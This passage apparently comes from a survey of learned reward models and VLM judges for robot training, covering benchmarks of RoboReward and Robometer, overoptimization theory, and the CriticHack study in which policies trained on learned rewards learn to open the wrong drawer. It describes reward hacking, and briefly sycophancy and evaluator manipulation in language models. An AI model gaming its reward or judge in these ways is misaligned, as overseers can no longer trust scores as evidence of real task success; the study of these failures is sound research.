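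The grades describe the final state. A 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, a 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means the robot has met every requirement. This scale was chosen after tests in simulation, where policies trained on a learned yes-or-no verdict did much worse than policies trained on learned progress scores. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale and are easier for people to apply consistently.

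With 45,072 graded examples, Lee and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tested these and 20 other models on 2,831 examples whose grades a person had checked. The measure was the mean absolute error,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat{r}_i - r_i\right|$$

where $r_i$ is the correct grade and $\hat{r}_i$ the predicted one. The larger RoboReward model came first, with an error of 0.665, or about two-thirds of a grade. GPT-5 mini, which had no special training for this, was close behind at 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots, had an error of 0.906.

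Without the manufactured failures in its training data, the smaller RoboReward model's error on the full test rises from 0.845 to 1.450. But on the RoboArena part of the test, where the failures are real, leaving out the manufactured ones changes almost nothing (0.806 with them, 0.797 without). The rest of the test comes from Open X-Embodiment, where the failures are manufactured by the same recipe as the training data, so some of the improvement may come from learning to recognize that recipe. But RoboArena uses a single type of robot, so we can't tell from it whether the extra examples help with others.

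Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks it hadn't seen before. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

In simulation, a reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policy trained on it, and results on the real robot fit this pattern. The predicted grades provided most of what a human judge would have for the drawer, but noticeably less for the monkey.

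### Robometer: learning from comparisons

Judging that a failed attempt was worse than a successful one is much easier than judging how much progress it had made after, say, twelve seconds. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than the survey, uses such comparisons to learn from failures that nobody had scored. Its dataset contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with human videos and simulations, and includes many failed attempts.

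Robometer, which is also built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, learns to make three predictions together. Training minimizes the sum of their errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

The first term trains Robometer to predict which of two videos better fulfills an instruction. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task. In others, one robot did the requested task and the other did something else. The remaining pairs combine a normal video with a version of it that partly runs backward, as though the robot were undoing its work. Both videos have the same number of frames, so that Robometer can't learn to just prefer the longer one.

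The second term trains the model to predict progress at each frame. In an expert demonstration of $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is $t/T$, so the robot counts as 50% finished halfway through the frames. The model assigns probabilities to ten bins between 0 and 1 and outputs the average. The last term trains it to predict whether the robot has succeeded yet.

A test on 976 videos collected at three institutions measured how well Robometer and two RoboReward models ranked failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task. The measure was Kendall's $\tau_a$, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. Robometer scored 0.64, and the RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Without ties, 0.64 would mean ordering 82% of the pairs correctly. A version of Robometer that learned only progress on successful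 demonstrations scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54 without failed attempts, and to 0.64 with them.

On a real arm, training with Robometer's scores raised the success rate of π0 from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes, while the smaller RoboReward model reached 55%. RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object. On a task with two stages, Robometer brought the success rate from 20% to 70%, and RoboReward brought no improvement. Robometer was also better at spotting failures in 100 recordings of another robot, with an average F1 score of 0.81 against 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most failures and raises few false alarms.)

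Robometer learns from preference pairs that its designers labeled automatically, without asking people. The rule was that success beats failure and doing the requested task beats doing a different one. Nearly anyone would agree with these judgments, which is why they are easy to produce at this scale. But they don't show which of two successful attempts a person would prefer.

### How good the current judges are

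By November 2026, the strongest general-purpose VLMs had overtaken both models at ranking finished attempts. The benchmark in the survey by Liang and colleagues contains 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks, with labels that record which parts of the task are complete at each moment. If a robot puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off, the credit goes away again. They tested 27 judges, including these:

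| Judge | Correlation with elapsed time in successful videos | Ranking finished attempts ($\tau_a$) | Noticing lost progress (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock that ignores the video | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder, 27 billion parameters | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
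| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

Researchers often use the first column to show that a reward model can recognize progress. This is a poor test, as the clock shows, because later frames in a successful video are closer to the goal, so a model can score perfectly without looking at the robot.

The ranking scores are good enough to be useful. For tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol's top-scored attempt was the most complete one at least three-quarters of the time. An attempt chosen at random would be the most complete less than half the time.

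All the judges are much worse at detecting setbacks during an attempt. When GPT-6.1 Sol received a whole video in order, it detected only 24% of the moments at which the robot lost progress, though 74% of its reports of lost progress were correct. When it compared two frames at a time, it detected 36%, but only a third of its reports were correct. RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to track such changes, and its score stayed the same in about three-quarters of the intervals where something changed, though Lee and colleagues designed it to grade complete attempts.

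In one video, a robot that is supposed to put books back knocks over the whole shelf. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores that nine judges gave this video. Five judges lowered the robot's score, but two gave it a higher score at the end than before the shelf fell.

General-purpose VLMs were fairly good at detecting when a robot dropped something, but hardly better than chance at detecting when it carefully put an object in the wrong place, since every movement looks right and the mistake is only apparent from the instruction. None of the 27 models had a way to report that the evidence was insufficient. In some videos the camera couldn't see the task at all, and most of the models that compared pairs of frames still reported progress.

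Better prompts may fix part of this. *D&A* (2026) has a VLM write a description of complete success before it scores the video, so that it compares the robot with a fixed standard and not just with the start of the same video. According to the paper, this method gives failed attempts suitably low scores and matches or beats specially trained reward models, with no training on robot data. This result and the table suggest that specialized training may soon matter less than a strong general model and a good prompt, at least for judging whether a robot completed the task it was given.

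### Success and approval

A yes-or-no verdict on success is the easiest judgment to check against people's. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 RoboArena videos from 32 frames each and agreed with the human verdict on 78. If anything, it was too strict on this question, labeling 17 of the 50 successes as failures but only 5 of the 50 failures as successes.

But people care about more than success. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), human annotators rated how well simulated robots did their tasks. They rated most of one policy's successful pick-ups highly, but gave low ratings to most of its successes at moving one object near another. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) applied safety rules to 24 robot policies and found that the policies with the highest success rates weren't always the safest. It also found successful but unsafe attempts on a real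 arm. A reward model that perfectly predicted success would still give the low-rated and unsafe successes the maximum reward.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested whether reward models pick up on such differences anyway. RoboArena's evaluators score each attempt as a whole, and they explain their choices by mentioning things like a shaky grasp or an unsafe collision. Tian and colleagues took pairs of attempts at the same task and measured the fraction in which a reward model preferred the same attempt as the human. Guessing would give 0.5. They tested Robo-Dopamine, GVL running on GPT-5, and ReWiND, which learns from successful videos and altered copies of them.

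The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of the pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement was in the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects around. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was 52% to 62%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Two examples show what the models miss. In a video that Tian and colleagues recorded on their own hardware, the instruction was for two robot arms to lift a lid and set it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In another video, a robot poured nuts from a cup onto a plate and spilled some beside it. Two of the models kept raising their scores during the spill.

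GPT-5 judged videos from the same project too strictly in OSCAR and too generously with GVL. In OSCAR, it was told to give one verdict and count only full completion as success, whereas with GVL it estimates progress throughout the video. Its generosity therefore depends at least partly on the question, although asking strictly about completion won't help it catch a task that was completed sloppily.

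Tian and colleagues blame a lack of "bad" data, because robotics groups tend to throw away recordings of spills and collisions. To test this, they gave GVL examples of failures along with its instructions. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for those videos improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. Cameras can't capture force or sound, but Tian and colleagues argue that people can evaluate these behaviors without either. That seems right for spilled nuts and bumped bowls, though a person in the room might notice damage that nobody could see in a video.

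VLMs are weak at judging safety even when the question is purely factual. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang (2026) asked three VLMs whether a robot was touching something or about to. The correct answers came from physics rather than human opinion. The best score on either task was a macro-F1 of 56%, an average of the F1 scores for each possible answer that counts rare answers as much as common ones. A model that can't tell whether an arm has hit the table is unlikely to predict that someone would object to it.

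### Learning how people want a task done

In the most direct effort to capture broader approval, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked people what they care about. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, annotators watched two attempts at a task and named the respects in which one was better, such as speed, hygiene or carefulness. If one robot grabbed toast with its gripper and another used a spatula but dropped it, annotators could say that the first did better at getting the toast onto the plate and the second at hygiene, instead of having to decide which was better overall.

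The reward model takes a video $\tau$ and a written criterion $l$, and learns from these choices through the formula

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ beats } \tau_2 \text{ on } l) = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1 \mid l) - r(\tau_2 \mid l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. The larger the difference, the closer it gets to certainty. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores, except that the score now depends on the criterion. Because the criterion is ordinary text, the model can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same thing.

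For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of videos and made over 1,477 judgments on 41 differently worded criteria. On four real-robot tasks, policies trained this way beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. When setting a table, robots trained only on success and failure learned where the plates go but often dropped them into place. As the robot improved, the annotators' criteria changed from whether it had folded the shorts at all to whether it had left wrinkles.

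Torne and colleagues evaluate the reward mainly through the policies it produces, so their results are better evidence of its usefulness than of how often it would agree with a new annotator. The reward also needs new human comparisons for each task, which general reward models were supposed to make unnecessary.

Other recent work handles narrower parts of the problem. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a model recognized which of several known styles a demonstration followed, with an average accuracy of 96.4%. Recognizing a style is different from predicting whether someone would like it. *R2S-Eval* (2026) aims to match human preferences overall by having a VLM describe how smoothly a robot moves and how it handles contact before choosing the better of two videos.

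People judge videos generated by a world model partly on whether the scene is physically believable. The reward model in *DreamTrue* (2026) agreed with people about visible defects 86% of the time on 4,893 clips, but its macro-F1 was only 74%. *RoboJudge* (2026) found that existing judges, including the strongest general-purpose models, agreed poorly with people about physical interactions.

Rocamonde and colleagues warned in 2023 that a reward will be wrong if the sentence describing the task leaves out something the person wants. Letting annotators add criteria fixes some of these omissions, but the task is still set in advance. An annotator comparing two videos of toast being served can object to a dirty gripper or a dropped slice. But if the person being served is allergic to wheat, both videos show a mistake that the comparison can't record.

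## What happens when an agent is optimized against an approval predictor?

A reward model's test results measure how well it scores existing videos. Once a policy trains on the model's scores, the videos change because the policy produces more of whatever scored well, including behavior that was rare in the test. A scoring error that hardly affected the test average can then determine what the robot does.

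### How optimization selects errors

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best available policy, measured by the true reward. For example, a predictor might score 999 out of 1,000 ordinary rollouts perfectly but give the maximum score to the remaining one, in which the gripper happens to cover the camera and the robot does nothing useful. The predictor's average error is at most one thousandth of the scoring range. But if covering the camera is easier than doing the task, a policy that maximizes the predicted score may learn to cover it every time.

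Less dramatic errors also matter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a predicted score $\hat{X}$ that equals the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow bell curves centered on zero, then an option with predicted score $\hat{x}$ has an expected true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

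When the noise varies as much as the true value does, a plan with a predicted score of 3 has a true value of 1.5 on average, and the other 1.5 is noise that the search selected for.

Noise like this makes results disappointing, but it doesn't make optimization harmful, since a higher score still means a higher expected value. When the true value falls, Gao and colleagues mainly blame behavior unlike anything in the predictor's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the predictor may learn that length is good in itself. A policy trained on its scores will then keep lengthening its answers well past the point where that helps.

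*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to compression. A reward model reduces a many-sided judgment to one number, so very different behaviors can get the same score, and optimization then favors those that are easiest to produce.

### Overoptimization in language models

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. Human ratings of every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They trained smaller predictors, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on that model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized language models against the smaller predictors and tracked how the 6-billion-parameter model scored the results.

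The stand-in's score rose at first and later fell, while the predicted score went on rising. Gao and colleagues plotted this against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. For reinforcement learning the fit was $R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$, which also rises and then falls. Larger predictors had a smaller $b$, so their scores held up under more optimization.

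A KL penalty, the usual precaution, did not help much. At any distance from the initial policy, the true reward was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. This is weak evidence against the worry that more capable agents will exploit a predictor more, because they tried only two sizes and thought neither was capable of deliberately manipulating its evaluator.

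How much optimization a predictor can support also depends on how many judgments it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the KL divergence that the designers allow. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. If the data are the bottleneck, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Extra optimization beyond that point adds nothing and risks making things worse. The formula fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons well, but the judge was again a large reward model, and the theory behind it assumes that the options' true values are independent draws from a bell curve.

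Small planners optimize weakly by this measure. Picking the best of thirteen candidates drawn from one policy gives a KL divergence of $\log 13 - 12/13$, or about 1.6, while Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 candidates, which gives about 10. They caution against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization, so the planner's figure is of little use for judging a policy trained for thousands of episodes.

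### The wrong drawer

A robot simulator records where every object ends up, so researchers can judge the outcome without a stand-in judge. In CriticHack, Luo and colleagues used these records to measure what robots learned from visual reward models.

The main task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it was already slightly open. Luo and colleagues counted a wrong-object failure if the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. They put all other failures in a second category, and in most of those the robot made little progress with anything.

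The robot ran a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of arm movements. The policy had learned from demonstrations, never from a learned reward, and it opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained all 252 million parameters of the refining network, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and 5,040 attempts per run. After eight frames of video, Robometer estimated the probability that the robot had succeeded, and that estimate was the reward.

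Other runs started from the same policy but used different rewards. One reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Runs with this reward are a control, showing whether a change comes from the reward model or would happen in any training on this task. The table gives the change over 512 test attempts per policy, in percentage points, averaged over three to five runs. Most margins of error are between 3 and 5 points.

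| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on any of the learned rewards made the robot better at the task, but it also made the robot more likely to open the wrong drawer, by at least as much. Training on the true reward improved performance without making this error more likely. All eight Robometer runs, including three that Luo and colleagues later added as a repetition, increased wrong-object failures by at least 7 points.

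Robometer's published recipe rewards progress throughout an attempt and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. This didn't prevent the problem in a related set of drawer attempts, where the estimate crossed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm facing a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials for each kind of policy, with no further training on the robot. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true reward. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true reward.

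### Why the usual checks missed it

Robometer passed the two checks that designers usually run on a reward model. It distinguished successes from failures, and the robot succeeded more often after training.

The standard measure for the first check is AUROC, which is how often the reward model scores a random success higher than a random failure. A perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer got 0.850 overall, but when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures, it got 0.539, barely better than guessing.

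Both numbers can be true because the overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 (17%) involved the wrong drawer, and Robometer easily recognized the others, with an AUROC of .914. So

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about .76. Robometer came close to this reversal for a policy with a different training history. Across the attempts collected in that study, its AUROC was .813 overall but .372 between successes and wrong-object failures.

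Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction and rescored the same videos with Robometer. With "pick up the cup," all the scores dropped to nearly zero. With "open the top drawer," attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (.60). Robometer's scores evidently depended on whether the task was to open a drawer, but only slightly on which drawer. RoboReward made the same mistake.

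The success rate rose because training replaced attempts that made no progress with attempts that opened a drawer. In five runs from the policy with the different history, 302 test attempts that had failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. The success rate alone would not show these new wrong-object failures.

### Which outcomes grow

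The mathematics of KL-penalized training explains why both outcomes grew. Suppose training finds the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward, $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))$ over rollouts $\tau$ of the new policy. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another cannot improve the total, so $r(\tau) - \beta \log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))$ must have the same value for every rollout. Rearranging this gives

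$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each rollout keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

For a whole class of outcomes $c$, such as wrong-object failures, the new share is the old share times the average factor within the class, divided by the average factor overall. When optimization is weak, $1/\beta$ is small and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so

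$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar{r}_c - \bar{r}}{\beta}\right]$$

Here $\bar{r}_c$ is the mean reward of the class and $\bar{r}$ is the mean over all rollouts. An outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the overall average, even if success scores higher.

On the drawer task, successes averaged .64 and wrong-object failures .61, against .32 for all attempts together. From these figures, the remaining failures must have averaged about .18. As an illustration, suppose that every rollout scored exactly its class mean, and set $1/\beta = 2$:

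| Outcome | Share before | Mean reward | Factor $e^{2r}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 1.43 | 47% |

The measured shares after training on Robometer were about 27% and 25%. This agreement does not test the theory, because $1/\beta$ was picked by hand and real scores vary within each class. But the table shows why Robometer's slight preference for the right drawer did not protect against wrong-object failures. A score gap of .03 multiplies the ratio of successes to wrong-object failures by $e^{0.06}$, an increase of about 6%, while both shares grow heavily at the expense of the other failures.

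Luo and colleagues applied the formula by reweighting each of the initial policy's 512 attempts, choosing $\beta$ to match the increase in reward that training had achieved. This predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The measured increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Some other predictions were much too large. For one reward, the predicted rise in success was 33 points, but the actual rise was 16. Training can also create behavior that the initial policy never showed, and reweighting old attempts cannot predict it. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

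*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. If agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones, training makes agreement more common, at least while optimization is weak. The paper also shows that the shift is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the initial model agrees. By this formula, a behavior that the initial policy never shows can't become more common, however well it would score.

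### When the optimization is stronger

As $1/\beta$ increases, the exponential factor puts more weight on the highest scores, and class means stop being a good guide. Suppose, still with the drawer figures, that all successes score .64, while nine-tenths of wrong-object failures score .58 and the rest score .88. The .58 and .88 are invented, and they keep the mean for wrong-object failures at .61. The other failures still score .18.

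| $1/\beta$ | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 10 | 43% | 56% | 2% |
| 30 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

Success rises and then collapses, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues. The reward model is the same in every row. The overrated attempts made up only 1.4% of the initial rollouts and hardly mattered until the optimization was strong enough to find them.

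Luo and colleagues saw this collapse in a simpler setup. They froze the policy and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy to start from. In one run, the mean Robometer score rose from .30 to .79, but wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. A selector trained on the true reward reached 54 successes with the same 24 patterns, so good choices had been available.

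Planners that pick the highest-scoring of several candidates also have a version of this problem. Shapira and colleagues show that, if ties are negligible, drawing $N$ candidates from one policy and executing the one with the highest score multiplies each rollout's probability by $N U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the fraction of the policy's rollouts that score no higher. With thirteen candidates, a rollout at the 99th percentile becomes about 11.5 times as likely, while a median one keeps only 0.3% of its original probability. How well the planner does therefore depends almost entirely on whether the top-scoring rollouts are good. In the drawer study with the different starting policy, of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, 13 had opened the wrong drawer.

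Optimizing less avoids the collapse, but it doesn't make the robot choose the right drawer. In that study, wrong-object failures had already increased by the earliest checkpoint and kept increasing along with success. Stopping sooner would have led to fewer of these failures but lost some of the improvement in success.

### A check before training

Designers can check the condition before training because it depends only on the initial policy's rollouts. They collect one set of attempts from that policy, label each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures have a higher mean reward than the attempts they compete with, training should make them more common. In CriticHack, this check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

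Deciding which attempts an outcome competes with requires some knowledge of the policy. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt. On a second task, a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by position rather than color, so stacking the decoy meant not stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between attempts that stacked the decoy and attempts that stacked the target.

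When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two starting positions, regardless of which cube it was. With the decoy in that position, its stacks averaged .67 and the target's .55, so the check predicted that training on Robometer would go wrong. That training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on the true reward eliminated them. When Luo and colleagues swapped the cubes, the position bias favored the target, and training on Robometer reduced wrong-object stacks from 18% to zero. A designer who had tested only this second arrangement would have concluded that the reward model worked well.

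In another variation, the target stayed where it had been in the bad case, but the policy trained on a mixture of near-red and blue decoys. Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy low. Because the policy chose one position for both colors, it learned to take the target every time, even next to the near-red decoy that it had otherwise learned to stack. So whether a policy exploits an error in one situation can depend on which other situations it trains on.

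*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found something similar in language models trained on the verdicts of automatic checkers. The formula for KL-penalized training treats each prompt separately, but in practice one set of parameters handles all the prompts, often with little or no KL penalty. The models exploited the checkers' mistakes more when the same shortcut worked on more of the prompts, and giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed this effect.

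The check was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues fully trained a policy, and they made seven of the nine predictions in advance. In their experiments with the selector, the gap between an outcome's mean reward and the overall mean was also far more informative than the usual accuracy test. Across the drawer settings with Robometer, the gap had a correlation of .80 with the change in wrong-object failures, compared with .10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

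But the check only covers failures that somebody thought to label. Luo and colleagues knew to look for the wrong drawer, but if the robot had been opening the right drawer and scratching the cabinet, those attempts would have been counted as successes. The initial policy also has to produce the failure often enough to measure the failure's mean reward. The evidence comes from two tabletop tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward.

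### Putting the objects back

If a robot that moves the wrong object scores well because something visibly moved, one remedy is to hide that movement from the reward model. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues restored the recorded scenes, moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the eight frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames with the original instruction. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction didn't name, the new frames showed the robot next to an unchanged cabinet.

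This lowered the mean reward of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27. Successes still averaged .61. After training on this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the true reward. In the bad stacking arrangement, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

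Simpler remedies didn't work. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back still led to 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 attempts. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the ranking worse. Giving no reward whenever an object the instruction didn't name had moved by more than 1 mm was too strict, because the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

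The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can put objects back and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also hides side effects along with the mistakes it is meant to catch, which is a drawback for anyone who wants predicted approval and not just predicted success. If the arm knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the new frames will show the glass standing upright again, so the reward model can't penalize the damage.

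### When the judge rewards failure more than success

The reward in CriticHack roughly matched the task, but *From Demonstrations to Rewards* describes a case where it didn't. A simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, Qwen3-VL looked at frames from the attempt so far and answered 1 if the task was complete and 0 if it wasn't. The policy was trained with these answers as its reward. Across five runs, its reward kept rising, but it never put the nut on the peg.

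The judge's errors on demonstrations of this task help explain why. The researchers cut off each demonstration at every possible moment, producing clips that ended before the task was complete and clips that ended after. The judge wrongly answered 1 for only 5.3% of the incomplete clips, but it correctly answered 1 for just 0.6% of the completed ones. An unfinished attempt was therefore more likely to earn a reward than a finished one, so training on these rewards gave the policy no incentive to complete the task.

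False successes and missed successes harm learning in different ways. Lee and colleagues give examples of both from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which awarded 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as instructed. A missed success slows learning because the robot gets less credit for doing the right thing, while a false success can teach the robot to do something other than the task.

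*From Demonstrations to Rewards* attacks false successes by rewriting the judge's instructions and leaving the judge itself alone. A second VLM sees the current instruction, a labeled demonstration and some clips that the judge got wrong, and proposes a better instruction. The program keeps the new version if it increases

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of incomplete clips that the judge correctly rejects and TPR is the share of completed clips that it correctly accepts. The small factor makes avoiding false successes by far the main priority. It also creates a trap, since an instruction that makes the judge always answer 0 scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. To get around this, the researchers repeat the search ten times from different starting points, with 100 steps each, and keep the best result.

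When the robot had to put a can into the correct compartment, the judge given the original instruction accepted every completed clip but also 26.1% of the incomplete ones. With the rewritten instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the completed clips and none of the incomplete ones. On the nut task, the share of incomplete clips it accepted also fell to zero, though it still accepted only 14.9% of the completed ones. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better than those trained with the original ones, by up to 40 percentage points in simulation. On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, they did about as well as policies trained on a hand-written measure of success.

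Some of the rewritten instructions are strange. Under one, the judge must look for a small green dot near the spout of a coffee machine before accepting that a mug is in place. Another describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the model identifies it as red. An alternative instruction for closing a box requires lifting the box off the table. These rules fitted the three demonstrations used to find them, but they have little to do with what a person would check, and the researchers warn that the method could overfit if the visual conditions change.

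The demonstrations are also all successful, so the only failures the search learns from are attempts that haven't finished yet, and none shows a robot carefully completing the wrong task. An instruction could score perfectly on these clips and still let the judge reward a robot for opening the wrong drawer.

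## What changes when the judged future is itself imagined by a world model?

The drawer robots practiced in a simulator that computed where every object ended up. Many robotics groups now use a video world model instead, so the policy practices in generated video and an approval predictor scores the video. This saves a lot of labor, because real practice requires somebody to put the objects back after every attempt and keep the arm from breaking anything. But the reward now depends on two learned models, and an error in either can cause a failed attempt to be scored as a success.

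### Practicing in generated video

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) used this method in *World-VLA-Loop* to train a robot arm to pick up a cup and place it on a green plate. Each practice run begins with a recorded camera image. A policy called OpenVLA-OFT proposes the next 24 movements. The world model takes these movements and the most recent frames, and generates the 24 frames it predicts would follow. The policy then uses the generated frames to propose its next 24 movements. A typical simulated task takes about ten of these rounds, and the policy sees only generated video after the first image.

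An evaluator marks each run as a success or a failure, and the training algorithm compares the runs in groups of eight. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives run $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is the run's reward, $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. The update makes the movements in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely.

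Suppose two of the eight runs get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Each success has an advantage of 1.62, and each failure has −0.54. If only one run succeeds, its advantage rises to 2.47. If all eight runs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A rare success therefore has a large effect on a weak policy, which helps if the success is real. But if all eight runs failed and the evaluator marks one as a success, the policy learns to repeat a failure.

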